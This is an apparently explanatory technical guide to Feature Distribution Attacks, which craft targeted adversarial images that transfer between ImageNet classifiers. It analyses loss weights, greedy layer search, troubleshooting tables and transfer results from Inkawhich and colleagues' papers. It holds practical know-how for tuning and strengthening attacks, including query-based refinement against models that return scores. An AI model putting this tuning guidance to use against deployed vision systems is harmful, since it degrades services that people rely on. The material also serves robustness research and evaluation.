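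A tester could apply the Logit attack's change to FDA by raising each classifier's logit $s$ instead of $\log p$. Each layer's gradient would then have a factor of 1 throughout the attack. The drawback is that a layer already scoring 99.99% would get as much weight as one scoring 2%, whereas log loss shifts the weight to the lower-scoring layer.

### Why such small weights could matter

In attacks from ResNet-50 on DenseNet-121, the feature-distance term and the output loss each roughly doubled the targeted success rate in the paper that introduced it, even though their weights look far too small to have any effect. With a weight of $10^{-6}$, a perturbation that moves a feature map by a distance equal to the map's own length contributes only a millionth to an objective whose main term runs from 0 to 1. Inkawhich and colleagues report finding the weights by experiment, using a line search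 in the NeurIPS paper, and don't explain why such small values work.

One explanation, which is an inference from the formulas, is that the extra terms take over once the auxiliary classifiers saturate. An attack follows gradients, so the size of a term matters less than how strongly it pulls. The classifier's pull on its own logit under log loss is $1-p$, which becomes as small as the weights when $p$ is close enough to 1:

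| Classifier's probability $p$ | Logit $s$ | Pull $1-p$ | Weight of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | $10^{-2}$ | |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | $10^{-4}$ | output loss (NeurIPS) |
| 0.99999 | 11.5 | $10^{-5}$ | distance, ResNet-50 (NeurIPS) |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | $10^{-6}$ | distance (ICLR) |

This is possible because the normalisation scales the combined gradient back to full size in every round, however small it has become. When the classifier's part has almost vanished, a term with a weight of $10^{-6}$ can therefore determine the whole step.

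The explanation requires the classifiers to saturate early in a run of ten rounds, and a measurement in the ICLR paper bears on this. To measure how well each layer separates the classes, Inkawhich and colleagues perturbed images in tiny steps, for example 0.00005 on the 0 to 1 scale, and counted the steps until a classifier gave 99.9%. They subtracted the average count for an image's own class from the average count for another class. The differences range from about 40 to 100 steps, depending on the network and the layer. At the example step size, that many steps make a change of 0.5 to 1.3 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is less than the 1.6 that a normal attack moves each pixel value in its first round.

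The full distance to the target class is somewhat longer because it includes the subtracted steps, but these should be few, since most of the photographs already look like their own class to the classifier. A single large step may also achieve less than many small ones of the same total length, because the small steps can correct their direction. At 99.9% the classifier is not yet saturated, because its pull is still ten times the output-loss weight and a thousand times the smaller distance weight. But if the logit rises from −7 to 7 in about one round and continues at that rate, it passes 14 in the second. It is therefore plausible that the classifiers saturate within the first few rounds, at least the fully connected ones in the ICLR paper. For the convolutional ones, the NeurIPS paper reports only that the attacked layers end up at nearly 100%, which could mean 99% or 99.99999%.

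The table also assumes that a change in the pixels moves the logit, the output loss and the distance by similar amounts, but the distance probably moves less. Over an attack, the logit may rise by 20 or more, while the relative distance may change by about 1. If the logit is 20 times as sensitive to the pixels as the distance is, a distance weight of $10^{-6}$ makes the distance term's gradient as large as the classifier's only when the logit reaches about 17. At around the same point, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p$ to exactly 1 and the classifier's gradient becomes zero, so any positive weight is then enough for the distance term to outweigh it.

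If this account is right, the classifiers act more like a condition the image has to meet than like one term among several. The early rounds raise $p$ until it is nearly 1. The later rounds mostly increase the distance or lower the output loss, and if $p$ drops as a result, the classifier's influence grows again and restores it. With $\gamma = 10^{-4}$, the balance is near $p = 0.9999$. Raising $\gamma$ to $10^{-3}$, as the NeurIPS team did for surrogates trained on small subsets of ImageNet, moves it to about 0.999, which is still very high.

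This would explain why the exact weights seem to matter so little. The workshop paper swaps the NeurIPS paper's distance weights for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, a tenfold change in each case, and its attacks still work well. This is weak evidence, because those attacks also use different layers and mostly different networks. The NeurIPS paper also says that the results are not very sensitive to these settings, within reason.

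It would also explain why plain FDA does worse. With a single term, the normalisation cancels the shrinking factor, so the attack keeps raising a logit that is already very high. The later rounds may then only fit the image more closely to one classifier on one surrogate. With the extra terms, those rounds have other quantities to optimise.

Neither the ICLR nor the NeurIPS paper links to code for the attack that would show whether the weights are applied as the formulas suggest. The code might leave out the division by $\|f_l(x)\|_2$. A ResNet-50 feature map with 200,704 numbers of typical size 0.5 has an $L_2$ norm of 224, so the distance term would then be 224 times as strong as the formula implies. Even so, its effective weight would be only about $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and it would still have much influence only when the classifiers are saturated.

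A tester can check the explanation on their own surrogate by recording the L1 norm of each term's gradient in every round, before summing the gradients. The classifiers' gradients should dominate the first rounds and then fall to the level of the other terms or below. The tester can also replace $\log p$ with the logit $s$ and keep the weights the same. The classifiers' gradients can then no longer shrink, so a distance weight of $10^{-6}$ should have almost no effect. The explanation is wrong if targeted success doesn't fall back to roughly the level of plain FDA after this change.

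### When a run goes wrong

The final success rate does not show why an attack failed, so it helps to log every classifier's logit, the surrogate's probability for the target class, the relative distance, and the gradient norm of each term in each round. Logits are more useful than probabilities because 0.9999 and 0.9999999 look the same when rounded. The tester also needs a second network to stand in for the black-box model. The NeurIPS team tuned their layers with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, using each as the stand-in when the other was the surrogate.

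| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| All classifiers are nearly certain after a few rounds, but the stand-in rarely returns the target class | The classifiers have saturated and no longer guide the attack | Add the output loss or more layers |
| The distance keeps growing while the classifiers' logits fall | The distance term swamps the classifiers | Lower $\eta$ |
| The surrogate is certain of the target class, but the classifiers' logits stay low | The output loss swamps the classifiers, and the attack has become close to TMIM | Lower $\gamma$ |
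| Removing an extra term leaves the image almost unchanged | Its weight is too small for it ever to take over | Raise the weight tenfold and repeat |
| Success on the stand-in is still rising in the last round | Too few rounds | Run longer with smaller steps |
| The image fills with "not a number" values | A gradient of zero divided by its own norm | Raise the logits, or add a tiny constant to the norm |

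The last of these can happen in plain FDA once the probability rounds to exactly 1. It can also happen at the start if the objective contains the distance term, because the altered image is then identical to the original, so the distance is zero and its gradient is undefined. PyTorch's built-in norm returns a gradient of zero in this case, which is harmless if the objective has other terms, but a hand-written square root of a sum of squares gives a gradient of "not a number". An attack that uses only the distance term therefore needs a small random change to the image before the first round.

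Adding layers slightly shifts the balance between the output loss and the classifiers. With five layers, each classifier has a weight of one fifth, while the output loss keeps its full weight. The output loss then matches a single classifier's pull at $p = 0.9995$ instead of 0.9999. The distance term is inside the sum, so its balance with the classifier at the same layer does not change.

Ten rounds may well be too few, given the 300 that Wang and colleagues allow, but increasing only the number of rounds is not a fair test. At a decay factor of 1, old gradients never fade, so the gradient of round 100 is only one of a hundred in the running total. It can reverse the direction of change only for pixel values whose total is already close to zero. The NeurIPS team found that momentum did harm in a separate 200-round experiment that started from random noise and had no pixel budget, so they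 chose a baseline without it. A tester who wants a longer run should therefore also try a decay factor below 1, and should search for the weights again because the classifiers will be saturated for a larger part of the run.

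## Choosing the layers to attack

None of these objectives determines which layers to attack, and the choice has a large effect on transfer. Inkawhich and colleagues chose layers by trial and error, attacking one after another and counting how often the images transferred.

### A sweep through three networks

In the ICLR paper, Inkawhich and colleagues used DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 in turn as the surrogate and tested the altered images on the other two. For each of the 38 layers that had auxiliary classifiers, they altered validation photographs from the ten chosen classes, targeting each of the other nine classes in turn. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so each layer's result is based on at most 4,500 attacks per black-box model.

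The best layer of DenseNet-121 was the output of the third of its four dense blocks, where the attack with the feature-distance term had an average targeted success rate of 34%. The same attack averaged 18% at the best layer of ResNet-50, the fifth of the six blocks in the third group, and 2.3% at the best layer of VGG-19, about the 14th of 16 convolutions.

Attacks using VGG-19's best layer produced the target label about one-fifteenth as often as attacks using DenseNet-121, so a tester should choose a good surrogate before spending much effort on comparing its layers. The tester should then rank layers by targeted success rather than error rate, because attacks on early layers caused many errors but seldom produced the target label.

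The later test with all 1,000 classes used only the DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 layers that had performed best earlier, so it does not show whether other layers would work better with that many classes.

### How deep the "middle" is

On the ICLR paper's scale, the best layers appear to be just past the middle: number 7 of 13 on DenseNet-121, 8 of 13 on ResNet-50 and 5 of 9 on VGG-19. But the numbering starts partway into each network. Layer 0 is the eighth of DenseNet-121's 58 dense layers, the fourth of ResNet-50's 16 blocks and the ninth of VGG-19's 16 convolutions. Counting from the input gives a different picture:

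| Surrogate | Best single layer | Among its blocks or convolutions | Among all layers with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | end of the third dense block | 42 of 58 dense layers (72%) | 87 of 121 (72%) |
| ResNet-50 | fifth block of the third group | 12 of 16 blocks (75%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| VGG-19 | about the 14th convolution | 14 of 16 convolutions (88%) | 14 of 19 (74%) |

The last column uses the layer count in each network's name. VGG-19's two percentages differ so much because the network ends in three fully connected layers. Its position is approximate because the paper's table labels all eight candidate convolutions "512".

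By either count, the best "middle" layers lie about three-quarters of the way to the output or deeper. A tester who started at the eighth of ResNet-50's 16 blocks would be well short of the best block. The close agreement in the last column is partly luck, since the sweep skipped some layers. On DenseNet-121, for example, the nearest layers tested on either side of the best one were at 69% and 76%, and the optimum could be anywhere between them.

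### Searching for several layers

FDA(N) needs a set of layers, and trying every set is expensive. The NeurIPS paper lists 14 candidate layers for ResNet-50, from which one can choose five in 2,002 ways. Inkawhich and colleagues used a greedy search instead:

1. Set aside 200 validation photographs. Attack them from each layer alone, and keep the layer with the highest targeted success rate on a second network.
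2. Combine that layer with each of the others in turn, and keep the best pair.
3. Go on adding the most helpful remaining layer until there are five, the point at which they found that performance levelled off.

With 14 candidates, this takes 14 + 13 + 12 + 11 + 10 = 60 trials. At one target per photograph, those trials require 12,000 attacks, less than a sixth of the 75,000 used for each main result in the paper. DenseNet-121 has 16 candidates, so it needs 70 trials instead of 4,368.

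The search added the layers in this order, with depth measured in blocks for ResNet-50 and in dense layers for DenseNet-121:

| Step | ResNet-50 | Depth | DenseNet-121 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | group 3, block 5 | 75% | dense block 3, layer 18 | 62% |
| 2 | end of group 2 | 44% | end of dense block 2 | 31% |
| 3 | group 3, block 2 | 56% | dense block 3, layer 10 | 48% |
| 4 | end of group 3 | 81% | dense block 4, layer 8 | 86% |
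| 5 | group 2, block 3 | 38% | dense block 2, layer 10 | 28% |

For ResNet-50, the search started with the layer that had performed best in the ICLR sweep. For DenseNet-121, it chose a layer at 62% depth, which the earlier sweep had not tried, over the previous best at 72%, which was also a candidate. The auxiliary classifiers and the step size had changed since the sweep, and the new search used only ResNet-50 as the black-box model, whereas the 34% was an average over two. The different choice may also be partly due to chance. With 200 attacks, a success rate of 20% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the search can easily misrank layers that perform about equally well.

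The full results for DenseNet-121 against ResNet-50 show another weakness of adding layers one at a time. Without the output loss, attacks reached the target 20.4% of the time with one layer, 22.3% with two, 22.2% with three, 43.7% with four and 44.4% with five. A tester who stopped at the first step that brought no gain would have missed nearly half of the final success rate. The fourth layer was a candidate from the start, but another layer ranked above it in each of the first three steps. Either it helps mainly in combination with the others, or the 200 photographs gave a misleading ranking. With the output loss included, adding the fourth layer raised the rate only from 41.7% to 49.4%, perhaps because the output loss already has some of the same effect as a late layer.

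Inkawhich and colleagues acknowledge that a greedy search may miss the best set. A quick check is to remove each of the five layers in turn and measure the success rate again, which takes only five more trials. This can also save a lot of training by identifying layers that add little. The fifth layer added 0.7 points in this pair and 0.5 in the reverse direction, yet covering every ImageNet class at that layer takes another 1,000 classifiers.

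### One search for every black-box model

The search requires a second network's labels for thousands of altered images. An attacker cannot use the real black-box model for this without sending it queries, so the method would be much less useful if the best layer were different for every black-box model.

In the ICLR sweep, success rates differed between black-box models, but for a given surrogate the curves of success against depth had the same shape. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* repeated the comparison with a different attack, using four surrogates and testing each on the other three networks, and also found similar trends across black-box models. The best layer therefore seems to depend on the surrogate rather than the black-box model, at least among convolutional networks of this kind.

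In the NeurIPS paper, Inkawhich and colleagues turn this into a sandbox procedure. The attacker takes two of their own networks, treats one as the surrogate and the other as the black-box model, and searches for the best layers. The attacker then uses those layers to attack the real black-box model. The team searched with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and reused the resulting layers for every other black-box model.

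ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 were each the stand-in for the other, so the attacks between them, in both directions, were used for tuning and also reported as results. Tuning used separate photographs but the same black-box models, so these two results may be better than an attacker could expect against an unfamiliar network. The other six pairs in the main results are a fairer test, although two of their black-box models, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201, are larger versions of the surrogates.

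Nakka and Alahi (2025) provide more recent evidence in *NAT*, an untargeted attack on single channels, which they call neurons. They trained a generator, a network that turns a photograph into an adversarial image, for each of the 512 channels in a layer of VGG-16. They ranked the generators by how well they fooled a held-out network and kept the best 40.

The lists chosen with DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 have 32 channels in common, whereas two random lists would share about three. When Nakka and Alahi tried all 40 generators on each image, the two lists gave average success rates within about one percentage point of each other on convolutional, transformer and hybrid networks. This supports the sandbox idea only indirectly, because trying all 40 hides some differences in ranking and the channels are all within one layer. The generator ranked first using DenseNet-121 also did over four points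 worse on average than the one ranked sixth, although the ranking was made after only brief training.

A tester with only one suitable network could try the rule in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019). This attack strengthens the effect of an existing perturbation at one layer, which it chooses by plotting how strongly each of the surrogate's layers is disturbed and taking the last peak. The rule was designed for a different objective, so its choice may not suit FDA.

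### What moves the best layer

The best layer depends on the surrogate's training data, although it seems not to depend on the black-box model. When Inkawhich and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 15 broad classes instead of 1,000 narrow ones, a new search selected later layers. It started at 88% depth, and all five layers lay between 69% and 94%, compared with 38% to 81% for the 1,000-class surrogate. A tester who retrains a surrogate should therefore repeat the search, even if the architecture is the same.

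The best layer also depends on the attack's objective. The statistic-alignment attacks compare the altered image with a single photograph of the target class, using feature-map statistics that don't depend on where things are in the picture. With random target classes, their best layer on ResNet-50 was the same as FDA's, but on DenseNet-121 it was almost at the end of the network. When the attacks aimed for the second most likely label for the original photograph, which is much easier to reach, the best layer on ResNet-50 was also close to the end.

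*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) gives the opposite advice. Its attack adds random noise to a layer's features and does not try to match a class. It worked best at the first layer of all four convolutional surrogates, where the noise acts much like random changes to the input.

| Attack | Best layer of ResNet-50 | Best layer of DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
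| FDA, one layer | 75% | 72% (ICLR) or 62% (NeurIPS) |
| Statistic alignment, random target | 75% | 97% |
| Statistic alignment, second most likely label | 94% | 93% |
| Feature augmentation | first layer | first layer |

Choosing a layer at a fixed percentage of a network's depth is not a safe rule, even within one family of networks. *Exploring Transferable and Robust Adversarial Perturbation Generation* (2021) found that its attack worked poorly at the bottom and top layers and better in between. But it followed an earlier protocol and used "layer3" of ResNet-101 and "layer2" of ResNet-152. If these names mean the ends of the third and second groups, as they do in PyTorch, the first comes after 30 of 33 blocks (91%) and the second after 11 of 50 (22%).

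The best layer to attack can also depend on what the black-box model classifies. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trained generators on ImageNet surrogates and tested them on models for other kinds of images. Attacks on shallow and middle layers transferred better to those models, while attacks on deep layers transferred better to other ImageNet models. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, attacking the eleventh block worked best against models that distinguish fine-grained categories, and attacking a shallower block worked better against models with coarse categories. The independence found in the FDA sweep may therefore not hold when the black-box model has a very different task.

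NAT adds little evidence about which layer to attack, because it tested only layer 18 of VGG-16, which an earlier attack had recommended. Nakka and Alahi list this as a limitation and explain that training generators for other layers would have taken too much computation. If the numbering includes activation and pooling layers, as PyTorch's does, layer 18 corresponds to the eighth of 13 convolutions. That is halfway through the 16 layers with weights, and shallower than FDA's best layer on VGG-19. Nakka and Alahi also note that the earlier attacks needed at least one held-out model to find the best layer.

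### Vision transformers

The FDA sweeps covered only convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and updates the tokens in a series of blocks. None of the studies here includes an FDA-style layer sweep on a vision transformer, and the evidence from other attacks is mixed.

In the feature-augmentation study, the standard transformer ViT-B/16 worked best as a surrogate at block 5 of 12, but its success rate changed little from block to block. The other three transformer-type surrogates had different best positions, and the success rate of one, Visformer-S, fluctuated sharply. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that the last layer of DINOv2 ViT-S, a general-purpose image model, was the most effective to attack. According to the paper, this is unsurprising because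 the classification and segmentation heads it tested take that layer's tokens as input. This setup is closer to a white-box attack than to transfer between separate networks.

FDA depends on intermediate features being similar across models, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) gives reason to doubt that they are. It adjusts a ResNet-50 surrogate to match a ViT-B's features at the last layer, because intermediate features differ too much between models.

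The results in NAT also suggest that an advantage at a middle layer may not carry over to transformers. The earlier attack on the whole of layer 18 changed the predicted label on 71.5% of images, averaged over 16 convolutional black-box models, compared with 59.2% and 60.9% for two attacks on the final layer. On seven transformers, its rate was only 15.5%, slightly below the final-layer attacks' 16.0% and 17.9%. The layer may not be the cause, because these attacks also differ in their loss functions and another attack on a middle layer reached 18.9%. Still, a tester whose black-box model might be a transformer should include a transformer among the sandbox networks and check that the order of the layers is the same on it.

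A transformer surrogate requires a new sweep from the first block to the last. For a standard 224 × 224 image, every block of ViT-B/16 produces a 14 × 14 grid of tokens with 768 numbers each, plus one extra token for the whole image. Without the extra token, the grid has the same form as a convolutional feature map, so the NeurIPS classifier design would fit all 12 blocks. A full sweep would require 12 classifiers per target class.

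## How often the attack transfers between ImageNet models

Inkawhich and colleagues ran a large transfer test in each of their 2020 papers, using the layers they had chosen. Both tests draw targets from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, cap the perturbation at 16/255 and run ten rounds. Every black-box model is an undefended convolutional network.

### One layer, three objectives

In the ICLR test, Inkawhich and colleagues attacked the best single layer that their sweep had found on each surrogate, DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50. They picked one random target class per photograph and averaged over four random sets of 10,000 photographs. The standard deviation of every figure was below 1%. Each cell gives the error rate and then the targeted success rate, in percent:

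| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMIM | 45.5 / 2.2 | 48.6 / 1.4 | 44.3 / 2.9 | 46.7 / 1.3 |
| Plain FDA | 64.3 / 18.1 | 64.9 / 15.5 | 56.4 / 12.6 | 54.6 / 6.9 |
| FDA with source-class term | 91.9 / 23.4 | 91.9 / 21.7 | 87.3 / 15.9 | 85.3 / 10.2 |
| FDA with feature-distance term | 81.7 / 30.9 | 81.2 / 29.0 | 82.6 / 24.3 | 78.9 / 15.9 |

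When attacks are transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, plain FDA reaches the target class about eight times as often as TMIM. Subtracting the source-class probability raises the error rate by 27.6 percentage points but targeted success by only 5.3, so most of the added errors are labels other than the target. The feature-distance term adds less error than the source-class term but more than twice as much targeted success. Among the images that ResNet-50 misclassifies, the share labelled with the target class is 5% for TMIM, 28% for plain FDA, 25% with the source-class term and 38% with the feature-distance term.

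This is a little surprising, because the feature-distance term favours no direction either. One possible reason is that the source-class term stops contributing early. Once the goose classifier's output is close to zero, so is its gradient, but the feature distance can keep growing until the last round.

### Five layers and the output loss

In the NeurIPS test, Inkawhich and colleagues ran each attack on eight pairs of networks. As in the TMIM result described earlier, each table entry covers 75,000 attacks, five for each photograph. Sampling error is therefore under half a percentage point, even if the five attacks on a photograph always succeed or fail together. This doesn't include how much the result would change with another trained copy of the same network.

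They added a second baseline, TMIM+SGM, which weights the gradient differently in a network's skip connections and in the blocks that those connections bypass. They retuned it for targeted attacks, since the published settings were for untargeted ones. These are the targeted success rates in percent, and every FDA version here includes the feature-distance term:

| Surrogate and black-box model | TMIM | TMIM+SGM | One layer | Five layers | One layer + output loss | Five layers + output loss |
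|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 19.4 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 13.6 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 17.1 | 29.7 | 42.3 | 51.6 |
| ResNet-50 to MobileNetV2 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 22.9 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 20.4 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 50.1 |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 20.6 | 44.4 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
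| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 35.3 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 77.1 |
| DenseNet-121 to MobileNetV2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10.7 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 24.4 |

The full attack, which uses five layers and the output loss, averages 47% over the eight pairs, compared with 2% for TMIM and 4% for TMIM+SGM. It averages 45% on the six pairs not used in the layer search. It beats every other version except on ResNet-152, where the version with four layers and the output loss reaches 53.2%.

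TMIM's 0.1% on MobileNetV2 looks odd. The attack caused errors on 54.9% of the images in that pair, and if those errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels, about 0.05% of the images would get the target label. If the figure is correct, TMIM's targeting barely worked on this pair, though it was well above chance on the other seven. The figure may be a misprint, so the ratio of 229 that it implies is too doubtful to quote.

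When the attack transfers from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, adding the output loss to the five-layer attack lowers the error rate slightly, from 94.2% to 90.9%, but raises targeted success from 38.6% to 57.9%. The share of errors that land on the target class rises from 41% to 64%. A tester who only wants to cause mistakes would do better without the output loss.

### Whether the gains add up

The table serves as an ablation because it includes results with and without each component. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the one-layer attack scores 19.4%. Adding four more layers raises this by 19.2 points, and adding the output loss instead raises it by 20.9. Adding both raises it by 38.5 points, compared with the 40.1 expected if the two gains were independent. In the reverse direction, the separate gains are 24.0 and 17.0 points, but adding both raises the score by only 29.7 points, compared with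 a sum of 41.0.

The other pairs follow the same division:

| Surrogate and black-box model | Gain from four more layers | Gain from output loss | Sum of the two | Gain from both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 19.2 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.4 | 11.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 12.6 | 25.2 | 37.8 | 34.5 |
| ResNet-50 to MobileNetV2 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 14.1 | 15.8 |
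| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 24.0 | 17.0 | 41.0 | 29.7 |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 23.8 | 12.1 | 35.9 | 27.4 |
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 | 32.9 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 41.8 |
| DenseNet-121 to MobileNetV2 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 13.7 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains for every black-box model, but with DenseNet-121 the gains always overlap, so the combined gain is smaller than the sum. A ceiling could explain some of the overlap on DenseNet-201, where adding the gains would bring the success rate to 98%, but the other three pairs are far below 100%.

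DenseNet-121's fourth layer accounts for much of the overlap. It is the deepest of the five, with only eight dense layers and the final classification layer after it. Adding it produces a large jump against VGG-16 (26.0% to 42.6%) and DenseNet-201 (37.1% to 67.5%), as it did against ResNet-50. When the objective already includes the output loss, adding the layer gains only 4.4 points against VGG-16 and 5.9 against DenseNet-201, so the small gain against ResNet-50 in that case was not specific to one pair of models.

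ResNet-50's fourth layer is also its deepest, at 81%, but it adds only 7.1 points on DenseNet-121. The second and third layers, which are shallower than the first, add more there (11.6 points without the output loss and 14.9 with it), so they contribute something the output loss does not.

The intermediate layers contribute far more to the attack's success than the output loss does. TMIM, which is essentially the output loss alone, reaches DenseNet-121's target label 3.0% of the time. Matching features at one layer raises this to 19.4%, and combining that with the output loss raises it to 40.3%, nearly double the sum of the separate rates. Without the output loss, the estimated target-class probability drops sharply in the last layers of both networks, and adding the loss presumably counters that drop.

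One layer plus the output loss is a good starting point for a tester, since it achieves 73% of the full attack's average success with a fifth of the classifiers. With a DenseNet surrogate, a late layer is the obvious next one to try, unless the attack already uses the output loss, in which case it is probably not worth the effort.

### The same attack, 30.9% and 20.4%

The one-layer attack in the NeurIPS table is nominally the best attack from the ICLR paper. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, it scored 30.9% in the earlier paper and 20.4% in the later one, about twice the drop already noted in the reverse direction. These drops are much too large to be sampling error. Several settings changed between the papers:

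| Setting | ICLR paper | NeurIPS paper |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of DenseNet-121 | end of the third dense block | layer 18 of that block |
| Layer of ResNet-50 | group 3, block 5 | the same |
| Auxiliary classifiers | fully connected | convolutional |
| Training batches | "unbiased", with no further detail | equal numbers of positives and negatives |
| Step size | 1.6/255 | 2/255 |
| Distance weight, DenseNet-121 | $10^{-6}$ | the same |
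| Distance weight, ResNet-50 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Photographs and targets | sets of 10,000, one target each | 15,000, five targets each |

Both papers ran TMIM, so it serves as a control. Its targeted success was nearly the same in both, at 2.2% and 2.3% in one direction and 2.9% and 3.0% in the other, so the choice of photographs is an unlikely cause. This also suggests that the step size is not the main cause, although FDA might be more sensitive to it than TMIM is.

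The change of layer probably explains little of DenseNet-121's fall from around 31% to 20%. The old layer was among the candidates in the NeurIPS search, and if it had still scored around 31%, even a search on 200 photographs would probably have ranked it above one scoring 20%. More likely, the old layer also did worse under the new settings. The distance weight can't explain the fall either, since it stayed the same for DenseNet-121. The best remaining explanations are the classifiers or the way they were trained. This is only an inference from two tables, and a tester who has both designs can settle it by swapping only the classifiers.

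Error rates rose from 81.7% to 91.8% on ResNet-50 and from 82.6% to 90.3% on DenseNet-121. The later version causes more misclassifications but gets fewer images classified as the target.

Inkawhich and colleagues write in the NeurIPS paper that their method beats existing feature-space attacks by a factor of two to three. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the full attack is 2.5 times as successful as their own rerun of the one-layer attack, but its success rate is only 1.6 times the 30.9% they had published for the one-layer attack a few months earlier. With two or three layers and no output loss, the new attack reaches only about 22%, below the published one-layer result. The improvement holds in both directions, but part of its apparent size comes from the one-layer attack's lower success rate in the rerun.

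### One surrogate against several

An attacker can also improve transfer by using an ensemble of several surrogates, since a perturbation that works on many networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Inkawhich and colleagues compared adding a layer to FDA with adding a network to an ensemble attack on the output loss. They started the ensemble with the usual surrogate, then added DenseNet-161, ResNet-101, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, in that order. They weighted the networks equally and used momentum because it improved the results.

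FDA with one surrogate did much better than the ensemble in almost every comparison, for both errors and targeted success. The ensemble improved mostly in jumps, when a network from the same family as the black-box model was added. In attacks on VGG-16 from DenseNet-121, the jump came when the fourth network, VGG-19, was added. In attacks on ResNet-50, the jumps came with the third and fifth networks, which are both ResNets. Much of the benefit of an ensemble may therefore depend on guessing the right family, which an attacker who knows nothing about the black-box model cannot count on.

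The comparison ran the ensemble attacks for only ten rounds, the same as every other attack, and did not try FDA on an ensemble. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks mainly within their own category, then checking how well attacks from different categories combine. By that standard, it would be more useful to measure how much FDA gains from a second surrogate, which the NeurIPS paper leaves to future work.

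### Starting from noise

In the main tests, the attack has to suppress the photograph's original class, such as goose, as well as produce the target class, such as fire truck, and some pairs of classes are harder than others. To remove the effect of the original photograph, Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise and optimised it towards a random target class for 200 rounds, with no cap on the perturbation. They made 4,000 such images per attack on ResNet-50. The baseline was projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack on the output loss without momentum.

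| Attack on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 returns the target | Target in DenseNet-121's top five | VGG-16 returns the target | Target in VGG-16's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.1% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| One layer + output loss | 46.9% | 68.1% | 30.6% | 50.6% |
| Two layers + output loss | 58.6% | 78.8% | 38.0% | 62.5% |
| Three layers + output loss | 64.0% | 83.6% | 44.6% | 69.9% |
| Four layers + output loss | 65.8% | 85.3% | 48.1% | 73.0% |

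The ranking is the same as with photographs, so FDA's advantage doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the source images. The more interesting comparison is with the capped attack. Four layers with the output loss reached DenseNet-121's target on 57.3% of photographs under the 16/255 cap, so removing the cap, the goose and the limit of ten rounds raised the rate by only 8.5 points. A third of the images still failed on DenseNet-121, although the attacker could paint anything at all. In those cases the two networks apparently disagree about what the target class looks like, and a larger budget for the same attack would not help much. (All the FDA rows include the output loss, so this test can't separate its contribution from that of the layers.)

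### A head start for query attacks

Query attacks estimate a black-box model's gradient from its responses to slightly altered images, which can take tens of thousands of queries per image. An existing method, P-RGF, needs fewer because it starts with a prior, a guess at a useful direction, and uses the queries to refine it. FDA can supply this prior if the attacker is allowed to query the model.

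Inkawhich and colleagues took the prior from a transfer attack. They ran ten rounds on the surrogate alone, followed by five in which the surrogate's direction guided the gradient estimate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the black-box model, targeted success rose as follows:

| Queries | Prior from TMIM | Prior from five-layer FDA + output loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 57.9% |
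| 100 | 5.5% | 70.5% |
| 500 | 7.5% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 87.3% |
| 2,000 | 14.9% | 92.9% |

After 2,000 queries, the FDA version succeeds on 83% of the cases where the pure transfer attack had failed, compared with only 12% for the TMIM version, so FDA's advantage does not come only from its higher initial success rate. The queries helped most where transfer had been weakest. On MobileNetV2, 2,000 queries raised the success rate from 22.9% to 85.5% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 24.4% to 93.2% with DenseNet-121.

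The columns differ in both the image after the first ten rounds and the direction used in the last five, and the experiment does not separate their effects. It also has no run without a prior, so it can't show how much P-RGF would achieve by itself. The attacker needs more access than in a transfer test, because the estimate requires the model's scores, not just its label. For a provider that returns scores, a rate limit set to stop tens of thousands of queries may be too loose.

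### What to check in a transfer table

A figure such as 57.9% applies only to the conditions of its test, so a reviewer has to check them. The choice of target classes is the easiest to overlook. Both FDA tests use random targets, which is a reasonable average case, but an attacker who needs one particular label may find it much easier or much harder. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) added a test with low-ranked targets, labels to which the model assigns especially low probability for the image. They concluded that the usual easy settings can hide real differences between attacks and make comparisons misleading. A results table should at least report the spread over target classes, which neither FDA paper does.

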